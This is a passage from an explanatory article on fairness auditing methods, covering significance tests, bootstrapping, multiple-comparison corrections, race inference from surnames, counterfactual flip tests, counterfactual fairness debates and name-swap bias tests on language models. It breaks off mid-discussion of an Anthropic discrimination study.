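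A permutation test extends the same idea to any metric. The software shuffles the group labels among the applicants, recomputes the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. If men and women apply for different jobs, shuffling everyone together makes the comparison unrealistic, so Wang suggests shuffling only within similar cases, in this case applicants for the same job. Souligne and Subbian used permutations in the analysis that found FairLogue's glaucoma gaps consistent with chance. They still urged caution, because race and gender were only weakly associated with the outcomes in their data.

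The bootstrap produces a confidence interval instead of a p-value. If an audit covers 1,000 applicants, the software draws 1,000 times at random from that group, returning each person to the pool after the draw, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the metric on the resulting sample and repeats the process many times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. This works for ratios, precision and most other metrics, but only if the original sample represents the people the auditor cares about. According to Fairlearn's guide, that condition is likely to cause the most trouble in practice.

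The bootstrap can also fail for very small groups. If a model selected none of the 18 people in a group, every resample would contain no selected people, so the interval would run from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, a formula that Wang recommends for rates in small samples, gives 0% to 18%.

Repeated records can also mislead auditors. If an auditor fills in each of 10 application templates with 100 names, the 1,000 results are not 1,000 independent observations. Wang advises resampling whole templates. Counterfactual tests also need methods designed for paired results.

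These methods usually treat the model as fixed. Panero and colleagues argue that a developer should also check how much the result depends on the particular training data. In their nested bootstrap, the developer resamples the data, splits it into training and validation sets, resamples the training set, fits a new model each time, and measures its fairness on the validation set. The spread of results shows how often the training procedure would produce a model less fair than required. An outside auditor cannot do this with a vendor's finished model. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-controlled early warning systems, used 5,000 bootstrap samples for each metric but kept the learned parameters fixed, so its intervals exclude the variation that retraining would add.

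### What the toolkits compute by default

Fairlearn's reference page shows that its main class, `MetricFrame`, calculates bootstrap intervals only if the user sets the number of resamples and the quantiles to report. Otherwise, it returns each rate and gap as a single number. Fairlearn added bootstrapping in version 0.10, according to its *v0.10.0* release notes.

The AI Fairness 360 documentation lists dozens of methods for measuring a classifier, none of which computes a confidence interval or a significance test. Fairness Indicators can compute confidence intervals, but the sample configuration in the TensorFlow guide turns them off. An older version of the guide tells users to decide before each run whether to compute them, because TensorFlow has to recompute the metrics on 20 resamples. The Aequitas example on PyPI passes a significance level of 0.05 to the function that plots disparities.

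Some smaller tools put more emphasis on uncertainty. *Fairmetrics* (2025) describes bootstrap intervals for differences and ratios as its main advantage over similar packages for the programming language R. EquiBoots combines bootstrapping with built-in significance tests, and FairLens' *Significance Tests* describes bootstrap and permutation methods. SolasAI, a commercial tool, lets users set thresholds for statistical and practical significance but does not recommend specific ones.

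### Testing many groups at once

An audit that covers five groups, four metrics and five cutoffs involves 100 comparisons. If the model were perfectly fair and the tests were independent, about five would come out significant at the 5% level. With 20 such tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. It limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but it also hides many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the auditor reports. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, multiplied by the share of false alarms the auditor will tolerate. Suppose there are 10 tests and the auditor will tolerate 5%. The five smallest p-values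 might be:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | No |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |

The last "yes" is at rank 3, so the auditor reports that gap and the two ranked above it. This includes the second gap, even though its p-value is above its own threshold. If the other five p-values are all above 0.05, an uncorrected audit would report five gaps, Benjamini–Hochberg three and Bonferroni one. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, which an auditor cannot assume when several metrics describe the same people.

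Developers can also use corrections for multiple comparisons to hide a gap, since adding irrelevant comparisons makes it harder for any one result to count as significant. Wang recommends choosing a few primary comparisons before looking at the results and treating the rest as exploratory.

### Thin cells when attributes are crossed

Groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines attributes such as race, sex and age. The demonstration on the Aequitas site uses COMPAS records for 7,214 people, including 32 Asian people and 18 Native Americans, before any split by sex or age. In the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark of 48,842 people from the US census, some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 members, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one member.

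*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be for an audit to be able to show that the group is at a disadvantage. If a model rejects half of all applicants, the gap for a group of 10 is statistically significant only if at least 9 of them are rejected. If the model rejects 90% of all applicants, even the rejection of every member of a group is significant only if the group has at least 35 members, because a group of 35 facing the ordinary 90% rejection rate would all be rejected about 2.5% of the time.

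Their procedure uses a test similar to the z-test when each group contains at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian method that starts with a neutral assumption about the rates, updates it with the observed counts, and simulates many plausible values of the gap. If the middle 95% of those values excludes zero, the procedure reports a violation of demographic parity.

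A significance test takes group size into account, whereas a fixed threshold treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. But the test sets no minimum size for the gap, so in a very large group even a trivial difference would count as a violation. Combining the test with a threshold for practical significance would solve that problem. In a group of five, though, no test can reliably tell a real gap from chance, and an auditor may learn more by collecting more data or examining the individual decisions.

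### Why the largest gap is too large

Toolkit users often want one number to summarise the differences between many groups. Fairlearn's `difference()` function subtracts the lowest group's rate from the highest group's. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this number tends to exaggerate the true gap, because which groups have the highest and lowest rates in a sample is partly due to chance.

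Suppose a model selects every group at a true rate of exactly 50%, and the sample contains 50 people from each group. The largest gap would on average be:

| Number of groups | Average largest gap |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 points |
| 5 | 16 points |
| 10 | 22 points |
| 40 | 31 points |

With 10 groups, the highest rate would typically be about 61% and the lowest about 39%, giving an impact ratio of about 0.64. A perfectly fair model would therefore usually fail the four-fifths rule. The number of groups also distorts comparisons between attributes. An auditor who sorted the same people into 15 age groups and then into 40 language groups could conclude that language was the bigger problem even if the true gaps were identical.

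Lum and colleagues tested this by simulating 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups. All six summary measures they examined were too high, including the one in AI Fairness 360.

They propose using the variance of the rates between groups, because its bias has a simple formula. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' rates. In the example above, the sampling variance is 0.5 × 0.5 / 50 = 0.005, so an auditor can subtract 0.005 from the observed variance to get an estimate that averages zero, the correct answer.

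The bootstrap reintroduces the bias because each resample starts from rates that already contain chance variation and adds about the same amount again. The auditor therefore has to subtract roughly 0.010 to correct for both. In a simulation with 100 equally sized groups and no true differences, the 95% intervals from the ordinary bootstrap never contained the true value in 1,000 runs. With the double correction, they contained it 99.7% of the time. When Lum and colleagues applied both versions to a model trained on the Adult data, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in the true positive rate by race and by age, but the corrected ones included zero.

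Fairlearn's bootstrap has a related problem even with two groups. The highest rate minus the lowest can never be negative, so its interval will nearly always lie above zero, even if the model is fair. An auditor comparing two groups can avoid this by always subtracting in the same order, such as men minus women.

### Audits without recorded race

These calculations require each person's group membership, which an auditor may not have. US credit card and car loan companies, for example, must show that they do not discriminate by race, but they are generally not allowed to require applicants to state their race. Regulators and companies have therefore inferred race from surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

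BISG starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname and adjusts them for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and a white person is four times as likely as a Black person to live in a particular neighbourhood. The weights are 0.6 × 1 for Black and 0.4 × 4 for white, so someone with that surname and address has a 27% probability of being Black. The formula assumes that surname and address are independent among people of the same race.

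A US regulator used this method in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics objected that it overstated racial gaps. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) tries to explain why it might. The auditor usually assigns a person to a racial group if their estimated probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold, and leaves out anyone who doesn't exceed the threshold for any group.

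In the simplest example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. But an auditor who infers group from address assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poor one to B, and so measures a gap of 100 points. The errors do not cancel out, because the misclassified people from B are the ones who got loans.

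Chen and colleagues propose a weighted estimate that counts each person partly in each group. Someone from the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B. The table compares the two methods for this lender, the paper's second example, and an added case in which the lender favours group A.

| Lender's policy | True gap | Gap with assigned groups | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
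| Approves by neighbourhood only | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours B by 10 points within each neighbourhood | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Favours A by 10 points within each neighbourhood | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

The weighted estimate is exact if the lender treats neighbours of different races alike. It is too low if the lender favours the advantaged group among neighbours, which is the kind of discrimination an auditor most wants to find.

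Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications with known race, inferring race from location alone. Assigning groups overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the threshold for assigning a group from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63% and tended to increase the overstatement. With millions of records, a confidence interval around either estimate would be very narrow but could still miss the true gap, because it accounts only for sampling error.

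A model that infers group membership, such as race, more accurately may not give a better estimate of the gap in true positive rates, according to earlier work cited in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021). *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that an auditor using inferred membership can generally narrow the true gap only to a range of possible values. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) offers a way to estimate the error under different assumptions about how accurate the group probabilities are. An auditor can check those assumptions if the lender can persuade even a modest random sample of applicants to state their race.

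## Changing the protected attribute: counterfactual tests on tabular data

Group metrics compare different people, so a gap between men and women can come from anything that differs between the two groups. A counterfactual test compares each person with a copy whose protected attribute has been changed. This is easiest with tabular data, which has one row of recorded facts per person, because the auditor only has to change one cell. It is harder to decide which other facts about the person would have been different if the protected attribute had been different.

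### Flipping one cell

The simplest version of the test has four steps:

1. Copy an applicant's row.
2. Change the protected attribute in the copy and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the model on both rows.
4. Note whether the decision changed.

The auditor has to be able to run the model, so a file of past decisions is not enough. The test requires no labels.

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 applications and makes a male and a female version of each. The model produces these decisions:

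| | Female version shortlisted | Female version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Male version shortlisted | 458 | 42 |
| Male version rejected | 18 | 482 |

The model shortlists 500 of the male versions and 476 of the female ones. In 940 pairs, both versions get the same decision. Only the male version is shortlisted in 42 pairs, and only the female version in 18.

McNemar's test uses only the 60 pairs in which the decision changed. If being female helped as often as it hurt, those pairs would split about evenly. The statistic grows as the split becomes more lopsided:

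(42 − 18)² / (42 + 18) = 576 / 60 = 9.6

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 9.6 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. The z-test for two selection rates would not detect the effect, because it treats the 2,000 versions as 2,000 unrelated people. It would compare 50% with 47.6% and give a p-value of 0.28. Pairing removes the variation between applicants, since both versions of an applicant have the same qualifications.

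McNemar's statistic measures only the balance between losses and gains. If there were 30 of each, the statistic would be 0 even though sex had decided 60 applications, so an auditor should report both counts. If the model always gives the same output for the same row, a single pair with different outcomes proves that the attribute affected that decision. The significance test is needed only for the wider claim that the model would put women at a net disadvantage among future applicants.

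### What the flip misses

A hypothetical lender's model approves everyone in the north of a city and no one in the south. The north is home to 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 300 of 1,000 Black applicants, so the approval rates are 50% and 30%, for an impact ratio of 0.6. But race is not one of the model's inputs, so changing it never changes a decision, and an auditor using this test could report no discrimination.

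*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) reports a similar case at Amazon in 2016. The company's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery did not explicitly use race, yet it left out minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood got the service.

Analyses that statistically control for people's other characteristics, such as Souligne and Subbian's follow-up on glaucoma surgery, have the same weakness, because some of those characteristics may be proxies for race or gender.

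Changing only the protected attribute can also produce records of people who are unlikely to exist. Age and education are correlated, so changing a surgeon's age to 19 produces a row unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output for that row may reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

One remedy is to change the proxies too. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a tool that resets a list of protected attributes and proxies to the values of the advantaged group, scores the candidate again, and flags the decision if it changes. On US census data, the tool scored 0.963 at identifying decisions that the protected attributes had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. However, Barach defines such a decision as one that changes when the tool resets the listed features, so the score partly measures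 the tool against its own definition. The list for the census data contained only sex, race and whether the person was over 40, which makes the experiment close to an ordinary flip. The test misses any proxy that is not on the list. Barach reports that correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but not to parity, because features counted as merit, such as education, still correlated with the protected attributes.

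### Generating rows and searching for failures

An auditor who changes the protected attribute only in existing rows may miss combinations of features that future applicants will have. Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, which generates its own rows. The user supplies the software to test, the valid values of each input, and an acceptable margin of error. Themis then draws a row at random, tries the other values of the protected attribute, and counts the row if any of them changes the decision. It keeps drawing until its estimate of the share of such rows is precise enough.

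Researchers ran Themis on 20 models trained on US census or German credit data. Twelve of the models came from methods meant to prevent discrimination. One of these, a decision tree trained to treat men and women equally, selected them at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart. Yet switching gender changed the decision for 11.27% of rows. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so a group metric would have missed them. For the same tree, switching race changed 38.4% of decisions.

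These percentages describe randomly generated rows, many of which match no real person, so they do not give the share of actual applicants affected. Themis can run on a realistic population if the user supplies one. The percentages also rise with the number of alternatives, because a row counts if any of them changes the decision. When Themis could change any combination of gender, marital status and race, 77.2% of rows counted.

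Galhotra and colleagues also proved that the gap between groups can never exceed the share of rows that flip, but the theorem covers the set of all possible rows, in which every postcode occurs equally often with every race. The lender above can have a gap of 20 points and no flips because its applicants live in a real, segregated city, where postcode is a proxy for race.

Random drawing can also waste most of its tests on rows that reveal no discrimination. *Fairness Testing* (Chen et al., 2022), a survey of the field, describes later tools that search for discriminatory cases instead. According to *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), one later generator produced 3.72 times as many successful test cases as Themis across 12 benchmarks. This helps a developer who wants examples to fix, but it doesn't help an auditor estimate how common the failures are, because the search deliberately targets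 them.

With the What-If Tool, the user does the search. In a demonstration by Wexler and colleagues, changing one person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 raised the predicted probability of a high income from 34% to 99%.

To find the most similar person with the opposite decision, the tool divides each numerical difference by that feature's standard deviation. For a category such as occupation, the distance is 0 if two people match. Otherwise, it is the probability that two people picked at random from the data would match. For example, two applicants might be 5 years apart in age and have different occupations. If the standard deviation of age is 10 years and two random people have a 10% chance of sharing an occupation, the distance between the applicants is 5/10 + 0.1 = 0.6.

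Students at MIT trained a model on more than 150,000 Boston police stops to predict whether the officer would search or frisk the person, then used this search on it. For many stops, the nearest case with the opposite prediction was identical except for the date, time and officer's ID. Age, gender and race mattered, as the students had expected, but the officer mattered most. A test that changed only race would not have revealed this. The finding concerns the students' model, though, and an officer's ID might stand in for something the records omit, such as the kind of patrol.

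### Matching people across groups

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) deals with proxies by comparing each woman with a man who holds a similar position among men. It pairs the two groups using optimal transport, which makes the total difference across all pairs as small as possible. Because the matches have to reproduce the whole male group, a woman's counterpart can differ from her in experience or postcode as well as sex. In practice, a neural network generates an approximate counterpart for each woman.

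They tried FlipTest on invented hiring data with two features, work experience and hair length. The model, built with a method designed to equalise hiring rates between men and women, hired 27% of 10,000 men and 30% of 10,000 women. Those rates would easily pass the four-fifths rule. But the model rejected 715 women whose male counterparts it hired, and it hired 1,215 women whose counterparts it rejected. The women it favoured had much longer hair than their counterparts. The model kept the hiring rates close by rewarding long hair, which hurt short-haired women and men with good experience.

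With exact matching, the two counts would differ by the gap in hires, about 300 people. They differ by 500, so the approximation introduced some error. When Black and colleagues matched a group to itself, where no decision should change, about 3% of people flipped in each direction. The hiring results, at 7% and 12%, are well above that.

A flipped pair is also weaker evidence than a flipped cell, because the two people differ in more than the protected attribute. The 715 women had much less work experience than their counterparts, which may justify the decisions. In another example, FlipTest matches people who have two to four prior arrests with members of a less often arrested group who have one. This is sensible if the extra arrests reflect heavier policing, but if they reflect behaviour that the model is right to consider, the match compares people in different situations. Matching alone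 does not determine which differences between the groups count as part of the unfairness, so someone has to decide.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, make that choice explicit with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. They call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group and had everything affected by group membership changed accordingly.

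A small example has four variables: group membership (G), a test score (X), ability (U), which nobody observes, and job performance (Y). The graph is:

G → X ← U → Y

Ability affects both the score and later performance. Group membership affects only the score, because group A has access to coaching that adds 10 points. The score is X = U + 10G, where U is ability and G is 1 for group A and 0 for group B.

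Take an applicant from group B who scored 65, at a firm that accepts anyone with 70 or more. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the hidden factor. Since 65 = U + 0, her ability is 65.
2. Intervene by setting G to 1 and leaving her ability alone.
3. Predict. Her score would have been 65 + 10 = 75, and the firm would have accepted her.

The firm's model is therefore not counterfactually fair, but it would be if it added 10 points for everyone in group B. The table shows what happens to this applicant under both models, and the result of an ordinary flip.

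| Model | Actual decision | Flip: group A, score still 65 | Causal counterfactual: group A, score 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 65, rejected | 65, rejected | 75, accepted |
| Score plus 10 for group B | 75, accepted | 65, rejected | 75, accepted |

The ordinary flip test passes the model that penalises her for missing out on coaching and fails the one that corrects for it. If the graph is right, an auditor who ran only the flip test would push the firm towards the worse model.

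Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else, so an insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, a regression that uses both colour and race is counterfactually fair, because the race term cancels the effect of race on colour. Like separate thresholds for each group, this requires knowing each customer's race.

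In general, the definition reads:

P(D = 1 after setting G to g | X = x, G = g) = P(D = 1 after setting G to g′ | X = x, G = g)

Here D is the decision, g is the person's actual group and g′ is any other group. Both sides of the equation condition on what is known about the same person, x and g. They are probabilities because the records rarely determine the hidden factors exactly. The definition is stricter than requiring group membership to make no difference on average. A model could meet that weaker requirement by treating half of a group much worse and the other half much better.

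In their main experiment, Kusner and colleagues used data on 21,790 US law students to predict first-year grades. They assumed that race, sex and a hidden factor they called knowledge all affect university grades and entrance test scores. A model that predicted from the inferred knowledge alone had a typical error of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for a model that used everything, including race and sex. Making the model fair therefore reduced its accuracy somewhat, as measured against grades that the researchers themselves thought were biased. They also assumed that knowledge is independent of race, which means that any average difference in test scores between races must come from something other than knowledge.

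Black and colleagues later used the same data to compare the causal method with FlipTest. For a model that predicted whether a student would finish in the top half of the class, the causal counterfactuals changed 811 decisions and FlipTest's matches changed 835, all in the same direction. The agreement is encouraging for auditors who have no causal graph, but it is unsurprising because both methods assume that knowledge has the same distribution in every race. If it does, people with the same rank in their own group will tend to have similar knowledge.

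### Which paths count as unfair

Sometimes part of a protected attribute's effect seems acceptable. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men but tended to apply to more competitive courses. In a graph with arrows from sex to the applicant's choice of course and from that choice to admission, sex affects admission only through the choice.

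Kusner and colleagues judge this path acceptable because applicants control their choice of course, and they offer a path-specific version of their definition. The auditor marks the paths that count as unfair, holds the variables on the other paths at their actual values, and changes the rest. For Berkeley, this means comparing a woman with a man who applied to the same course. An auditor who believed that schools had steered girls away from the less competitive courses would mark the path through course choice as unfair and could reach the opposite conclusion from the same data.

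*Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) gives a version for recruitment in which changing an applicant's gender may change the given name but leaves education unchanged, because education directly affects job performance. The ordinary flip is an extreme case of the same scheme, in which only the direct arrow from the attribute to the decision counts as unfair and every other path is acceptable, including the one through postcode.

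### Why data cannot confirm the graph

Data can rule out some causal graphs, such as one that implies two things are unrelated when they are correlated. But many sets of causal equations fit the same data equally well, and they can imply different answers about what would have happened to a particular person.

To see this, suppose half of group B scored 50 on the test and half scored 70, while half of group A scored 60 and half scored 80. Two accounts fit these scores:

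- Everyone in group B would have scored 10 points more in group A. The 50s would have been 60s and the 70s would have been 80s.
- Membership of group A helps weak candidates a lot and distracts strong ones. The 50s would have been 80s and the 70s would have been 60s.

The firm adds 10 points for group B and accepts anyone with 70 or more, so it accepts half of each group. Its decisions are counterfactually fair to every applicant under the first account but unfair to every applicant under the second, where each one would have received the opposite decision in the other group. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random could not show which account is correct, because it would reveal only one of each person's two scores.

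The second account is far-fetched, but some accounts in between are plausible, such as those in which coaching helps some people more than others. Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable" and say developers should treat their causal models as provisional. They suggest requiring approximate fairness under several competing models at once, which at least shows whether a result depends on one contested assumption.

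Auditors often have no credible causal graph to start from. Joshi left causal-graph measures out of the audit of reoffending forecasts because the literature contained no graph of what causes people to reoffend.

### Is it just demographic parity?

The firm in the last example accepts equal shares of both groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that this follows from counterfactual fairness. They reason that a counterfactually fair model relies on hidden factors that must be independent of group membership, so its decisions are also independent of group membership, which is demographic parity.

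They also argue the converse, that any model that satisfies demographic parity can be counted as counterfactually fair. If we declare the model's output to be the hidden factor, changing someone's group leaves that output unchanged, because a hidden factor is by definition unaffected by group.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) rejects the claim that the two criteria are equivalent. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, agrees that it leads to parity in the special case where the model uses only hidden factors that are independent of the protected attribute. It need not lead to parity if the model also uses characteristics that group membership does not cause but that are unevenly spread between groups. For instance, if one group moved to a city recently and is younger on average, a model that uses age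 could be counterfactually fair and still select the groups at different rates. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness do not guarantee parity either.

Silva mainly objects to inferring counterfactual fairness from parity, because calling a model's output "the hidden factor" does not make it a cause of anything. Silva's counterexample is a continuous version of the two accounts above. A model can satisfy parity exactly, but whether it is counterfactually fair still depends on how a person's score in one group relates to the score the same person would have had in the other, and no data can reveal that relationship.

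Silva is right on this point, but the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed. Their proof lets the developer choose the causal model after building the predictor. Read that way, the proof is a useful warning about audits. A vendor whose product satisfies demographic parity can always invent a causal graph under which it is also counterfactually fair, so a claim of counterfactual fairness means little without independent reasons to believe the graph.

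Rosenblatt and Witter also report that two simple methods for achieving parity beat three published counterfactual methods on fairness, accuracy and speed. This is weaker evidence against counterfactual methods than it seems, because for one of the three they used every feature except the protected attributes, whereas the original method allows only features that the protected attributes do not affect. Silva calls these two ways of choosing features diametrically opposed.

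*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if no hidden factor affects both sex and admission, a counterfactually fair admissions process must satisfy demographic parity. Under that assumption, an auditor can disprove a claim of counterfactual fairness using only selection rates. Berkeley would fail this test even if every course admitted men and women on identical terms, which is why the path-specific version of counterfactual fairness matters.

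### Can anyone change only a person's race?

All of these methods treat race or sex as something an auditor can hypothetically change while the person stays the same. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has challenged this for race, and Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu have challenged it for sex in machine learning. They argue that the neighbourhoods, schooling, expectations and treatment that a causal graph shows as effects of race or sex are part of what race and sex are as social categories. If so, an arrow from race to postcode misdescribes the relationship, and an auditor cannot change race as a separate attribute.

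An auditor who changes only the race column alters a record but leaves the social facts of race untouched. Changing everything connected with race produces a person with a different childhood, education and perhaps name, and it is unclear why that person's treatment should be the standard for the original applicant's. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that the definition has no definite meaning until someone chooses which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one close to the real world. Rosenblatt and Witter summarise the paper as concluding that counterfactual fairness may require an "incoherent theory" of social categories.

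Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers already run experiments of this kind. Researchers who randomise the names on job applications vary how an employer perceives the applicant's race, without having to imagine the applicant living another life. More generally, Kusner and colleagues regard a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if making them all together is not.

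The reply works well for the ordinary flip. If a model has a column for race or sex, an auditor can test whether its decisions depend on the value in that column. That question is clear whatever race turns out to be, and a dependence is worth knowing about. An auditor can likewise test whether a recruiter's decisions depend on the name they see.

Changing only how the firm perceives an applicant does not justify the full causal definition. The applicant from group B scored 65 because she had no coaching. That was years before the firm saw her application, so no change in how the firm perceives her would have raised her score. To defend the figure of 75, an auditor has to return to the idea of many specific changes and ask what she would have scored with coaching. This is a better question than what she would have scored as a member of group A, because researchers can estimate the average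 effect of coaching by offering it to people at random. But the auditor is then studying coaching, and has to argue separately that unequal access to it is unjust and that the firm should compensate for it.

The reply does not help with the lender that uses only postcodes, because its model receives no signal of race that a tester could vary. The impact ratio is still 0.6, and the remaining dispute is whether the lender has a good enough reason to use postcodes.

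## Counterfactual tests on language models

To run a counterfactual test on a language model, an auditor makes copies of a text, such as a résumé or a chat message, that differ only in one signal of who the person is, and compares the model's outputs. The auditor changes a name, a pronoun or a stated attribute because these texts have no column for race or sex. The output may be a score, a yes or no, the probability of a yes, a ranking or free text.

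Counterfactual tests take their design from field experiments on employers. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names, such as Emily and Greg, got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

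A model is easier to test than an employer. A recruiter might become suspicious after receiving several near-identical résumés, but an auditor can send a model thousands of versions of one application as separate requests.

### Choosing the names

If an auditor compares only Emily with Lakisha, a difference might come from those particular names rather than the groups they represent. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, therefore recommend several names per group, although they used only two. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each combination of four races and two genders, from lists based on US voter registration and mortgage records. It pairs them with common surnames that are strongly associated with one race in census data. Men and women of the same race get the same surname, so a comparison between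 them changes only the first name.

The auditor can also state the attribute outright, for instance by adding "Black woman" to the prompt. This makes the signal unambiguous, but developers train models to respond carefully when a protected attribute comes up. Young and Matthews suggest that an explicit label may therefore produce a more guarded answer than a name would.

### Allowing for random answers

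A single changed decision does not prove that the attribute mattered to a language model, because the same input can produce different outputs. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and their answers can vary between runs even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove this randomness.

An auditor has to rerun identical prompts to find out how often the answer changes even when the prompt doesn't. Young and Matthews cite a test of a clinical model that chose a different action in 8.7% of such reruns, and in 17.9% when the decision concerned controlled drugs. If a name swap changed 10% of that model's decisions, most of the changes would probably have happened anyway. Random changes should go both ways about equally, though, so McNemar's test can still detect a net disadvantage, which the flip rate alone can't show.

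Hiring models often rank candidates, and a small change in score may not change a candidate's rank. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) therefore puts the altered CV back into its original pool, rescores it while holding the other candidates' scores fixed, and compares the resulting change with the variation between ordinary runs.

In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) point out that the older toolkits AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas expect a single labelled population. An auditor who gives them two versions of each résumé has to reshape the data and loses the statistical power of the pairing. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, built their own nine metrics for rankings. In their example audit, one borderline finding concerned the neutral résumés, so no demographic signal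 can have caused it.

### Comparing free text with LangFair

It is harder to judge whether two paragraphs differ in a way that matters. LangFair, an open-source toolkit from the US health company CVS Health, offers several ways to measure such differences. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *LangFair* that results on a standard set of prompts do not represent how a particular system behaves, so users supply prompts from their own application.

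The toolkit first searches the prompts for words that refer to a protected group, such as "he" or "father". If it finds any, it creates pairs such as "What did he do next" and "What did she do next", sends both to the model and compares the responses. The package includes word lists for gender and race, and users can add others. The search could miss a résumé in which only the name suggests the person's gender or race, unless the list contained names.

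Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, defines the main comparisons:

- Sentiment: a classifier rates how positive each response is, from 0 to 1. At any threshold τ, the gap is |P(S′ > τ) − P(S″ > τ)|, where S′ and S″ are the ratings for the two versions. The metric averages this gap over all thresholds, and 0 means no difference.
- Wording: ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both responses and divides it by their length. A similar measure, BLEU, counts shared phrases.
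- Meaning: another model turns each response into a list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Identical texts score 1.

The responses "Then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work" share five of their seven words, so their ROUGE-L score is 0.71. The responses are equivalent, so Bouchard advises masking the gendered words before scoring, which raises the score to 1. LangFair also uses a classifier to count toxic responses. Such classifiers have biases and can flag harmless text as toxic because it mentions a minority group.

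Bouchard tested the metrics on five models and five sets of prompts. When the models summarised conversations, cosine similarity between the paired responses was about 0.9. For open-ended prompts such as "The man should work as" and "The woman should work as", it fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. Bouchard concludes that the models respond systematically differently to the two groups, but the low scores alone are weak evidence for this, because a model can finish an open-ended sentence in many ways and two responses to the same prompt would also differ. The gap in sentiment on these prompts was never more than 0.016. Comparing the scores with those for repeated responses to an identical prompt would show whether changing the group makes the responses differ more.

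Bouchard's broader finding, that results varied more between sets of prompts than between models, is more reliable. It means a company cannot learn much about its own application from a model's score on someone else's prompts.

### Two early studies by developers

Anthropic ran one of the first broad tests, on its model Claude 2.0. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write templates for 70 hypothetical decisions, such as whether to grant a visa, a loan or a job offer, with "yes" always the good outcome. They filled each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts, and recorded the probability that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes". In a second version, names signalled race and gender.

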